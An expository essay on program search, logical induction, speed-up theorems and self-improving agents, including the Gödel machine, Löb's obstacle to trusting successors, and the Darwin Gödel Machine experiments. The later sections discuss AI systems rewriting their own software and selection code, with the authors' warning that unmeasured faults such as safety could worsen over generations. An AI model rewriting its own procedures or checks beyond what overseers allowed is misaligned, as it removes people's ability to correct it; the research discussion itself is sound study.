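Ordinary probability theory doesn't determine how confident an agent should be about Antihydra. It assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent is certain of, which in effect assumes that the agent has already found every proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to assign probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

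*Logical Induction* and a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 80 cents means a probability of 80%. Each day a deductive process may prove more theorems, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is a strategy that a program can compute efficiently. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where the theorems proved so far determine which outcomes count as possible. A logical inductor is a computable way of setting prices that no trader can exploit.

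For example, suppose the market charges 30 cents for a share in "this digit of π is 7" for many digits that nobody has calculated yet. If a tenth of them turn out to be 7, a trader who sells 1,000 of these shares takes in $300 and pays out about $100. The trader can repeat this with further digits and increase its profit without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to lower such prices towards 10 cents, even though the definition of π determines each digit.

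Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it gains nothing by trading. Each day, the algorithm combines more traders from a list into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader can't exploit the market.

A logical inductor can also handle the task of printing 1 if and only if ZFC is consistent (Con). Suppose it learns from the theorems of ZFC and its price for Con falls towards zero. A trader could then buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. If ZFC is sound, it never refutes Con, so every share might still pay out, and the trader's possible gains are unlimited. The price therefore cannot approach zero, and a similar argument shows that it cannot approach one dollar. The inductor ends up with a probability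 strictly between 0 and 1 that the machine that prints 1 is correct, whereas PSP0 returns nothing.

The guarantee applies only in the long run. Finitely many bad prices give a trader a limited profit, which doesn't count as exploiting the market, so a logical inductor may be badly wrong about Antihydra today. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. But an agent could use the same idea by accepting a machine once it is confident enough that the machine satisfies the formula. The agent would lose one advantage of Kaiser's approach, which is that anybody can check a proof in finitely many steps without trusting the agent that found it.

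## Searching all machines and proofs, and what it costs

An agent that keeps Kaiser's demand for a proof has to find the proof as well as the machine. The simplest way is to try every machine and proof, as Kaiser's PSP0 does, but this takes far too long to be practical. Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter designed searches that waste much less time on bad candidates, though these have huge computational overheads of their own.

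### Kaiser's exhaustive search

For a formula about one machine, Kaiser's procedure has three steps:

1. Set a number, *length*, to 1.
2. Write out all machines and all proofs shorter than *length*, and check whether any of the proofs establishes the formula for any of the machines.
3. If one does, return the machine and the proof. Otherwise add one to *length* and go back to step 2.

Step 2 always ends, because there are finitely many candidates and checking each one takes finitely many steps. If some machine provably satisfies the formula, and its description and the proof are both shorter than N symbols, the search succeeds by the time *length* reaches N, because the candidates then include this machine and proof. If no machine provably satisfies the formula, step 2 fails every time and the search never stops.

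Kaiser adds that the search finds the shortest solution. The last line of the proof contains the machine's description, so the proof is longer than the description, and the search returns a machine whose proof is as short as possible. That machine may be very slow. For example, one could sort cards by trying every order of the pack until one is correct. It is easy to see that this works, so its proof might be shorter than that of a faster method, but 52 cards have about 8 × 10^67 orders. Anyone who wants a fast machine has to put a time limit into the formula.

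The number of candidates doubles with every extra bit, so there are 2^m · 2^n = 2^(m+n) ways to combine a text of m bits with a text of n bits. In Turing's notation, the six rows of the adding machine take up 70 letters and semicolons. The notation has seven symbols, so three bits are enough for each, and the whole table takes 210 bits. If the machine had a proof of 1,000 bits, there would be about 2 × 10^364 pairs of exactly these lengths. Kaiser's procedure would try even more, about 5 × 10^602 pairs, because by the time it reaches proofs of 1,000 bits it also includes machines of up to 1,000 bits.

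Most of this work is unnecessary. The last line of a proof contains the machine, so one can search the proofs alone, checking whether each is valid and whether its last line is the required formula with some machine's description filled in. There are fewer than 2^1001 proofs of up to 1,000 bits, or about 2 × 10^301. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would still need more than 10^265 times the age of the universe. A proof from the axioms of set theory that the adding machine works would surely be much longer than 1,000 bits, so finding it would take even longer.

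### Levin's universal search

Kaiser's search never runs a machine, whereas an earlier search by Levin runs all programs and tests what they produce. Levin's two-page 1973 paper is famous for another result, which helped found the theory of which problems are hard for computers. Trakhtenbrot (1984) reprints the paper in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* and notes that it states that an optimal search exists but doesn't describe one. In *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*, Gurevich calls the theorem about optimal search beautiful but virtually unknown, partly because it appeared without a proof.

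Levin writes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that Kolmogorov found the idea of an optimal search too abstract. Levin published it only because he had got into trouble with the communist authorities and friends advised him to publish everything he had while he still could.

The theorem concerns problems whose answers are easy to test. For example, it may take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is correct. Levin's search runs all programs, giving each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the total running time. It tests each output and stops at the first correct answer.

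The fractions must not add up to more than 1, and they won't if no program is the beginning of another. For instance, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, they would get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time.

An ordinary computer can carry out the search in rounds. In a round with a budget of 1,024 steps, a program of 3 bits gets 128 steps, a program of 10 bits gets one step, and longer programs get none. If no answer passes the test, the budget doubles and all programs start again. Suppose that a program of l bits needs t steps to find an answer, including the time for the test. It succeeds as soon as the budget reaches 2^l · t. Since budgets double, the first one that is large enough is less than 2 · 2^l · t, and all the rounds together take less than twice the last one. The total is therefore less than

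4 · 2^l · t.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives half this figure, but its derivation assumes that the program uses its entire allowance in the last round. If the program narrowly fails to finish in the round before, the search can take almost twice as long as the paper states.

Either way, the length of the program matters most. On a computer that carries out a billion steps per second, a program that needs 1,000 steps would by itself take a millionth of a second. If the program has 20 bits, 2^l is about a million, and the search takes between one and about four seconds. If it has 100 bits, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30, and the search takes at least 4 × 10^16 years, almost three million times the age of the universe.

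But 2^l does not depend on the input, so the search is slower than any given program by at most a fixed factor, however large the number to factorise. This is what Levin meant by optimal. If an input has no answer, nothing ever passes the test. As Trakhtenbrot points out, the theorem covers only inputs that have one.

The search needs a quick test of each answer instead of a proof. Testing whether a pack of cards is sorted is easy. However, a program that sorts one pack correctly may fail on the next. Kaiser asks for a machine that works on every pack, and testing a single output cannot establish that.

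Levin's search is itself such a machine. For every pack, some program outputs the sorted cards, and the search accepts only output that passes the test, so it always ends with the right answer. This argument amounts to a proof that the search meets the specification for sorting. Levin's search is therefore a ready-made solution to Kaiser's problem whenever every input has an answer that can be tested quickly, unless the specification also limits the running time.

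One can also use Levin's search to look for proofs, since a proof is easy to check. It runs programs that print proofs instead of going through the proofs in order of length. Suppose the shortest proof is 10,000 bits long but repetitive enough that a 300-bit program prints it. An exhaustive search has to try up to 2^10,000 proofs, while the factor in Levin's search is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, which is still huge but far smaller. Trakhtenbrot explains that the search in effect tries candidates in order of the length of the program that produces them plus the logarithm of its running time, so a long proof that a short program prints quickly comes before a short proof with no pattern.

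### Hutter's algorithm

Many problems have no quick test for a proposed solution. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the example of multiplying two square matrices. As far as Hutter knew, checking a proposed product took as long as calculating it by the fastest known method. Levin's search would have to repeat this check for every wrong product.

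Hutter's algorithm, M, starts with a program p* that solves the problem but may be slow, or with a formal specification of the function to compute. Given an input x, it searches for a faster program that provably produces the same output. It runs three processes at once:

| Process | Share of time | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Goes through all proofs. If one shows that a program p gives the same output as p* on every input and takes at most t_p steps, it adds p and t_p to a list |
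| B | 10% | Works out the bound t_p(x) for the programs on the list, and records which program has the lowest bound so far |
| C | 80% | Runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time starting again with the best program at that moment |

As soon as a program finishes in process C, M outputs its result and stops. M doesn't have to test the result, because process A has already found a proof that the program is correct. The time bounds let M run mainly one program. Without them, it would have to run all the correct programs together to find a fast one, and most of its time would go to slow ones.

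Let p be any program that provably does the same as p* and provably takes at most t_p(x) steps. Hutter proves that M takes no longer than

5 · t_p(x) + d · time(t_p, x) + c,

where time(t_p, x) is the number of steps it takes to calculate the bound t_p(x). With l standing for length in bits, the other two quantities are

d = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)),

c = 40 · 2^(l(proof) + 1) · O(l(proof)²).

The O means that the last factor is at most some fixed multiple of the square of the proof's length.

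The factor of 5 comes from process C. After choosing p, it needs a run longer than t_p(x) steps. The length of the runs doubles each time, so the first one that is long enough has at most 2 · t_p(x) steps, and all the runs up to and including it total fewer than 4 · t_p(x). Process C gets 80% of the time, so the factor is 4 / 0.8 = 5. Hutter could reduce it to slightly more than 4 by giving C a larger share, but this would make c and d larger. Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, describes the factor as slightly more than 1, but the 2002 paper doesn't reduce it that far.

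The term with d is the time taken by process B, which divides its time among the bounds much as Levin's search does among programs. The constant c is the time taken to find the proof. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of up to l bits, checking each one takes a number of steps proportional to l², and process A gets only a tenth of the total time.

Suppose that p has 200 bits, its time bound has 50 bits and takes 100 steps to calculate, and the proof has 1,000 bits. If we take the last factor in c to be exactly the square of the proof's length, then d is about 7 × 10^76 and c is about 9 × 10^308. The middle term is about 7 × 10^78 steps, which is negligible compared with c. The table applies these figures to inputs of different difficulty.

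| Steps that p takes | Upper limit for M | Limit divided by p's steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 8.6 × 10^308 | 8.6 × 10^299 |
| 10^308 | 1.4 × 10^309 | 14 |
| 10^311 | 5.01 × 10^311 | 5.01 |

The factor of five holds only for the last row. Because c is the same for every input, it becomes insignificant once the task takes long enough. For matrices, with a method that takes about n^2.81 steps for n rows, that requires roughly 10^109 rows or more, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

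Hutter says that the constants are tremendous, and that the paper could serve as a warning against ignoring them. He also discusses a simpler relative of Levin's search that gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the next program, and so on. If the list is ordered by length, about a million programs come before any 20-bit program, so a 20-bit program gets less than one step in 2^1,000,000. Levin's search would give it one step in 2^20. Even so, the simpler search is at most a constant factor slower than Levin's, because Levin's search is one of the programs on the list.

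If M has to solve the same problem for many inputs, process A can continue from where it left off, so c is added to the running time only once. This helps only if c is short enough to wait out the first time. Hutter also suggests using a good theorem prover instead of trying every proof. More speculatively, he proposes special proofs that a computer can check much faster. That would not be enough in the example, where it could reduce c by a factor of about a million but would still leave 2 × 10^301 proofs to check.

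The provability conditions are often easy to meet, since people who invent an algorithm can usually prove that it works and how long it takes. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, a correct program may have no good time bound that is easy to calculate. M can then use the program's actual running time as the bound, found by running the program and counting its steps. This makes the guarantee much weaker, because the factor rises from 5 to 5 + d. AIXItl, an agent with limited computing time that Hutter designed earlier, relies on a similar search.

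### Functions without a fastest program

M comes within a constant factor of every program that provably solves the problem. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, published in 1967, shows that for some problems no program can come within a constant factor of every program that solves them, whether or not there is a proof. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a blog post on the theory of computation, gives a simple case. It describes a problem with yes-or-no answers for which any program that takes t(n) steps can be replaced by one that takes log t(n) steps, with finitely many exceptions. Theew program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Blum's theorem allows any computable improvement in place of the logarithm.

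To see how this can happen, let T(k) be a tower of k twos, so that T(1) = 2, T(2) = 4, T(3) = 16 and T(4) = 65,536. Each tower is the base-2 logarithm of the next. We define a function f by going through the inputs n = 1, 2, 3, ... and crossing machines off the list of all machines. For each n, we run machines 1 to n − 1 on n, allowing machine i at most T(n − i) steps. We take the lowest-numbered machine that finishes in time and that we haven't crossed off. We let f(n) be 0 or 1, whichever differs from that machine's output, and cross the machine off. If there is no such machine, f(n) is 0.

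Suppose machine 5 computes f. We never cross it off, because crossing it off would mean it gave a wrong answer. After some input, we have crossed off every machine numbered 1 to 4 that we ever will. On every later input, machine 5 must take more than T(n − 5) steps, or we would cross it off.

A faster program can store a small table that shows for which inputs, if any, we cross off each of the first six machines. It then runs only machines from number 7 onward, for at most T(n − 7) steps each. Including the work of going back through earlier inputs, it takes fewer than T(n − 6) steps once n is large enough, and T(n − 6) is the logarithm of T(n − 5). This program also has a number on the list, and to beat it we need another program with a longer table.

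Each of these tables exists, because it has finitely many entries. But to fill one in, we have to know that certain machines will never finish in time on any later input. No general method can establish this, and Hutter notes that the sequence of ever faster programs is not computable. The programs also get longer as they get faster.

Hutter's result is compatible with Blum's because M considers only programs that have a correctness proof. *asymptotes in asymptotics* (2023), a blog post about universal search, likewise says that the guarantee would be false without the provability condition.

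We can find a correct program that has no correctness proof by applying Blum's theorem to M itself. Let M compute f, and assume that the axioms prove only true statements. By the theorem, some program N also computes f and takes at most the logarithm of M's time on almost all inputs. If N had a correctness proof, M would take at most 5 + d times as long as N, plus a constant, even if the only available time bound was N's actual running time. That is impossible for large inputs, since M takes exponentially longer. So N is correct, but these axioms cannot prove it. Kaiser's search could never return N either, whatever time limit we put into the formula.

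The proof system M uses cannot prove M correct either, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. Such a proof would also prove the system consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A stronger system may be able to prove M correct. For example, set theory can if M uses only proofs from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

Asperti concludes in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* that a problem need not have an inherent complexity. That doesn't mean every problem is like f, which we constructed for the purpose and whose values soon become impossible to compute in practice. According to *Favorite Theorems*, Blum also proved that some problems allow no great speed-up. His speedup theorem gives us no reason to think that sorting cards lacks a fastest method.

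### What is impossible and what is only slow

A faster computer would not overcome the limits that Turing, Gödel and Blum found. It still could not run a search that stops whenever there is no provable solution, or find a fastest program for f. The time exhaustive search takes is a different kind of limit, because there are only finitely many proofs of up to 1,000 bits, and nobody has shown that finding the right one requires going through most of them.

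In his 1973 paper, Levin includes the search for proofs of limited length among his examples, and remarks that nobody had proved that finding mathematical proofs takes more time than checking them. This is still unproved, and is a case of the question of whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect finding proofs to be much harder than checking them. If they are wrong and some program finds proofs of limited length quickly, Levin's search already runs that program, so it would find the proofs as quickly, up to the factor 2^l.

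Levin doubts that this factor has to be enormous. He argues that people evolved to jump about in trees, yet they prove difficult theorems, so their brains must have some efficient and quite general method of guessing. He admits that this is only a feeling, but has turned it into the open mathematical question of whether every algorithm for the hardest problems with easily tested answers can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs. If not, some algorithm for these problems cannot be sped up that much, even for selected inputs.

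The factor also depends on the programming language, because each extra bit in a program's length doubles the search time. Chedid recalls that Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction with programs, proposed in 1985 to store the solutions to earlier problems and let new programs refer to them. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of four parts that the searcher has already found for other problems, and a 5-bit reference is enough to pick out each part. The program then has only 20 bits, and the search takes seconds instead of 4 × 10^16 years.

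## Search procedures that improve themselves

Reusing stored solutions shortens later searches but doesn't change the search procedure. Kaiser wanted to improve the procedure too, by treating its improvement as another program search problem.

### Kaiser's loop

Kaiser's self-improving algorithm stores a search procedure, P, and a history of the problems it has received. At the start, P is the exhaustive search PSP0 and the history is empty. The algorithm divides its computing time between two processes. One uses P to solve each new problem as it arrives. The other repeats three steps:

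1. Write down the problem of finding a search procedure more efficient than P, and add it to the history.
2. Use P to solve this problem.
3. Replace P with the procedure found, and go back to step 1.

Because of step 1, the history also contains problems about improving the search, so a procedure's efficiency depends partly on how quickly it finds better procedures.

Kaiser compares the efficiency of search procedures on the solvable problems in the history and on similar ones. He can't use the usual measures, which describe how running time grows with the size of the input, because many program search problems have no solution and the search never ends. Two problems are similar if a few simple transformations, such as changing a number, turn one into the other. Under his first measure, one procedure is more efficient than another if it is faster on all these problems. His second measure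 adds up the times, with weights that depend on how similar each problem is to one in the history.

Suppose procedure A takes 10 seconds on a past problem and 100 on a similar one, while B takes 12 and 20. Under the first measure, neither is more efficient. If the similar problem counts half as much as the past one, A's total is 60 and B's is 22, so B is better under the second measure. Kaiser thinks the second measure might be more useful in practice. However, adding a new problem to the history can reverse the ranking under this measure, and the algorithm might then switch back and forth between two procedures. Under the first measure, a new problem can cancel a procedure's advantage but never reverse it.

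Kaiser's Fact 3 is about a target procedure, Q, which can be as efficient as we like. Suppose that, whatever the history, only a bounded number of procedures are provably more efficient than PSP0 and less efficient than Q. Then after some number of steps the algorithm will adopt Q, and so become at least as efficient as Q, because each replacement moves P closer to Q and there are only a bounded number of procedures in between.

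### The procedures in between

The assumption hardly ever holds literally, because we can add useless rows to a machine's table without changing what it does. If one procedure lies between PSP0 and Q, infinitely many do. These copies are harmless because each replacement must be faster than the last, so the loop never moves from one copy to another. Only the possible length of a series of real improvements matters.

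Suppose PSP0 takes a million steps on some past problem and Q takes a thousand. A version of Q that waits anywhere from 1 to 998,999 steps before starting is slower than Q but still faster than PSP0. Harder problems allow more such versions, so no single bound on the number of replacements holds for every history. But under the first measure, each replacement cuts the running time on this problem by at least one step, so there must be fewer than a million replacements. Each may still require a whole new search for a tiny gain. If each new procedure had to take at most half as long as the last, there could be at most 19 replacements.

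A more serious gap is that the loop may never reach Q. Suppose it adopts a procedure R that stores the answer to one old problem and prints it in the fewest possible steps, but is only slightly faster than PSP0 on everything else. No procedure can be faster than R on the old problem, so none is more efficient than R under the first measure, and the loop never improves again. Allowing ties would make further improvement possible, but Q still wouldn't replace R if Q were slower on the old problem. Limiting the number of procedures between PSP0 and Q doesn't help, because R isn't one of those procedures.

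Kaiser says that Fact 3 assumes an appropriate definition of efficiency, but he says the first measure qualifies. The measure would also have to make any two procedures comparable. He admits that even on the best computers, an algorithm that started from PSP0 would take a very long time to improve, and he expects that people would have to tune the measure by experiment.

### The Gödel machine

In Kaiser's algorithm, P changes but the loop around it does not. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that can rewrite all its software, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a program for acting in its environment, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe:

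- its hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- its own initial program;
- its environment, for example that some computable probability distribution generates its inputs;
- its rewards and costs, and the utility it should maximise, such as the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life;
- arithmetic and probability.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text. The machine can also read part of its memory and add what it finds to a proof, for example that four particular bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555.

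The proof searcher runs programs that print proofs, dividing its time among them much as Levin's search does. These programs can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which prevent them from adding an incorrect theorem. They can also propose a rewrite of the machine's software. The machine carries out the rewrite once it has proved that, at some time t in the near future,

utility of switching at t > utility of not switching at t.

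The second quantity depends on everything the old software would do later, including any better rewrites it would find. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left, earns 1 unit of reward an hour, and has found a rewrite that would earn 2 an hour but delete the proof searcher. Switching would earn 2,000. If the proof searcher would need another 100 hours to find a rewrite that earns 3 an hour, waiting would earn 100 + 2,700 = 2,800, so the machine shouldn't switch. If the search would take 600 hours, waiting would earn 600 + 1,200 = 1,800, so switching would be better.

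Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal" because starting it is worth more than waiting for any alternative that the present searcher would produce later. Far better software may still exist that the searcher would never find or could never prove better. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. Strictly, consistency isn't enough, because consistent axioms can still prove something false, so what they prove about utility must also be true.

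Schmidhuber points out that to compare a rewrite with everything it might do later, the machine only has to prove which has the higher utility, without calculating either one. For example, suppose the best possible policy is to keep pressing a lever, but the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. There may then be a short proof that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time it takes to install the change.

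The Gödel machine ignores any change to itself that it can't prove is an improvement, including improvements that Gödel's and Blum's theorems make unprovable. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks people can't do much where no proof exists either, but people often adopt a change because it worked in trials.

### Trusting a successor

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites can't ruin the machine, because a proof that the first rewrite is useful already covers its effects on later ones. The machine would therefore have to prove that its successor will make good decisions based on proofs that neither of them has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe this difficulty in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their "tiling" agents approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same,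 like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain the difficulty with a simple agent. It has a safe default action and a component that suggests others. It follows a suggestion only if there is a valid proof, in some formal system T, that the action is at least as good as the default. Now suppose it considers building a successor of the same design. To approve this, it needs to know two things:

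1. The successor will depart from its default only if T proves that the new action is at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it really is.

The agent can prove the first statement by reading the successor's program, because whether a program checks its proofs correctly is an ordinary question about a machine. The second statement is that T is right about these actions, which T can't establish about itself. The agent doesn't need the second statement to judge its own suggestions, because it has the proof and can draw the conclusion directly. It does need it for the successor's, because it knows only that some proof will exist.

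In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves the conditional, and let T* be T with the extra axiom "not φ". T* then proves that T doesn't prove φ. This is equivalent to T* being consistent, because "not φ" contradicts T only if T proves φ. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

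If T could prove the second statement for every action, it would prove that every action is at least as good as the default. The default would then have to be the worst action, which is absurd.

Adding the second statement to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what could go wrong with an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Any solution to Löb's obstacle has to avoid this "procrastination paradox". An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids it because it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

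The obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. According to Fallenstein and Soares, such a machine can't prove that a successor using the same axioms is reliable, and it has trouble comparing a rewrite with leaving its software alone. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged software might later "prove" anything and happen to adopt an excellent policy, so the machine can't show that the rewrite is better. The lever example avoids both problems, because a successor that only presses the lever needs no further proofs, and no policy could earn more.

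### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, and let each further system add the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and must stop. Fallenstein found a better sequence, in which every system proves only true statements and an agent using one system can trust a successor that uses the next, so the rewrites can continue indefinitely. This trust covers only statements that a checkable condition, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", holds for every t.

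Another approach limits what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean protecting part of its code from rewriting. The machine would then lose the Gödel machine's ability to rewrite any part of itself. One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid Löb's theorem.

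Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced proofs with probabilities, but Fallenstein showed that their system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimates based on arguments that fall short of proof. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such an estimator from trusting itself, but nobody yet clearly understands how it would work.

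These results cover only part of what a general agent would need. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that they apply to limited kinds of decision-making, such as accepting any action that is good enough. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists Löb's obstacle among the formal limits on self-improvement.

### Testing instead of proof

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" let a program modify itself without proof that the changes would help, and undid any that had not led to faster reward. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes to agents that write software. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that such a change helps. A new testing tool, for instance, may look useful but confuse the language model that uses it.

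Their agents consist of a fixed language model and Python code that changes, which determines the model's instructions, tools and way of working. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. This agent analysed the record of its own test results, proposed a new feature, and added it to a copy of its code. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it went into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

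Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. To save money, they first tested each agent on 10 tasks, then tested only the more promising ones further, on up to 200 tasks for SWE-bench.

| Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
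| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The two Polyglot rows show that the score from the search can overstate an agent's improvement. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, but the best later agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used to select it and only 16.5 on the full set, probably in part because it was lucky on those 50. The improvement was still real, since it carried over to other models and, less reliably, to the other benchmark. The changes were also sensible: editing single passages instead of whole files, making several attempts at a task, and using a model to choose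 the best one.

To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues had the unchanged first agent make all the modifications. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In another comparison, they kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent. If the archive had not kept these lower-scoring agents, the search might have abandoned that line.

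A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still performed worse than the leading commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting faults worse over generations.

Systems that test their changes instead of proving them useful lose the guarantee that each change is an improvement. If a Gödel machine's axioms are true, its proof covers every situation the axioms allow and the effects on all later rewrites. A test score covers only the tasks tried, and with 200 tasks chance can easily shift it by three or four percentage points. These systems also have to assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks will be better at modifying its own code. However,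 Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, because no agent has to prove anything about its successor.

Later systems try to test more of what the Gödel machine was supposed to prove. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's condition than the agent's own score is, because a rewrite's value depends partly on the rewrites that follow. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience.

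In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the code that maintains the archive and chooses parents stays fixed, as Kaiser's loop does. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits two systems, Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent, with making the procedure for modification editable too. Like the Gödel machine, these systems can change how they change themselves, but they do so without a proof that the new procedure will choose better than the old one.

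## Why a formal theory of agents assumes computability

The search procedures described so far start from a problem written as a formula. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such formula, because it has to learn how the environment responds while acting in it. Kaiser and Hutter both handle this case by assuming that a program can describe the environment.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter models agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other tape, which the agent reads before it acts again. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for every possible history.

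### Listing, weighting and running the candidates

Suppose an agent has two possible actions and receives one of two possible inputs in each cycle. For a life of ten cycles, a policy must fix an action for 1,023 different histories, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. In principle one could try them all. But if the agent's life has no end, even an infinite list leaves some policies out. By a diagonal argument, a policy that in cycle n does the opposite of what the nth policy on the list would do with the same inputs differs from every policy on the list. The same argument works for environments.

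Programs are finite texts, so we can list them. It follows that nearly all policies and environments have no program, and no finite description in any other fixed language. A theory limited to programs excludes nearly everything mathematically possible, but it can give every candidate a nonzero probability. This would be impossible for a class that nobody can list. If the probabilities add up to at most 1, no more than two candidates can have a probability of at least 1/2, no more than three can have at least 1/3, and so on. Going through these groups in order lists every candidate with a nonzero probability.

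Statisticians spread probability over classes too large to list, such as every possible bias of a coin. Each exact bias then has probability zero, which is harmless because similar biases lead to similar predictions. For an arbitrary environment, there may be no similar environments that lead to similar predictions, so giving it probability zero is a problem.

Giving a candidate a positive starting probability also limits how far it can outperform a predictor that averages all the candidates' forecasts and gives more weight to those that have done well. Sterkenburg (2026) proves this in a few lines in *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose a forecast that gives probability p to what then happens loses log₂(1/p) bits. If a candidate starts with weight w, the average gives every sequence at least w times the probability the candidate gives it, so the average's total loss can exceed the candidate's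 by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence.

Computability matters because it lets the agent run a program to see what it predicts, and drop the program if the prediction is wrong. Listing and weighting the candidates doesn't require computability, because machines that could look up answers to the halting problem would also have finite rule tables.

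### Assumptions about the agent and about the world

The original Church-Turing thesis supports the assumption that the agent is computable, because anything engineers can program is computable. The separate assumption that its environment is computable is closer to the physical thesis, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature isn't subject to statisticians' computability restrictions. Hutter thinks that the part of the world that matters to people seems mainly computable.

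The assumption of computability is weaker than it may sound because it allows for chance. A program only has to give each side of a fair coin a probability of one half, not predict the tosses.

Prediction doesn't even require an assumption about nature if one claims only that the average does almost as well as any competing program. It loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a program with weight w, and this limit holds for every sequence, including those that no program generates. Sterkenburg compares this claim with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that it would succeed if any method could. The claim doesn't carry over to agents that act, because an agent sees only the results of its own actions and never learns what reward a competitor would have received.

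### Kaiser's agent

Kaiser assumes that both the agent and the environment are programs. His agent stores the history of events and actions, a program called *model* that describes the environment, a program called *actor* that chooses actions, and two limits, *max size* and *max time*. Whenever an event occurs, the agent does the following:

1. It adds the event to the history.
2. It looks for programs shorter than *max size* that reproduce the history in less than *max time*. It keeps only the best, meaning those in which an agent could provably earn the most, and makes one of the shortest of these its new *model*.
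3. It looks for a proof, shorter than *max size*, that some program would earn more than *actor* in this model. If it finds one, that program becomes the new *actor*.
4. It adds one to both limits.
5. It carries out the action that *actor* chooses and adds it to the history.

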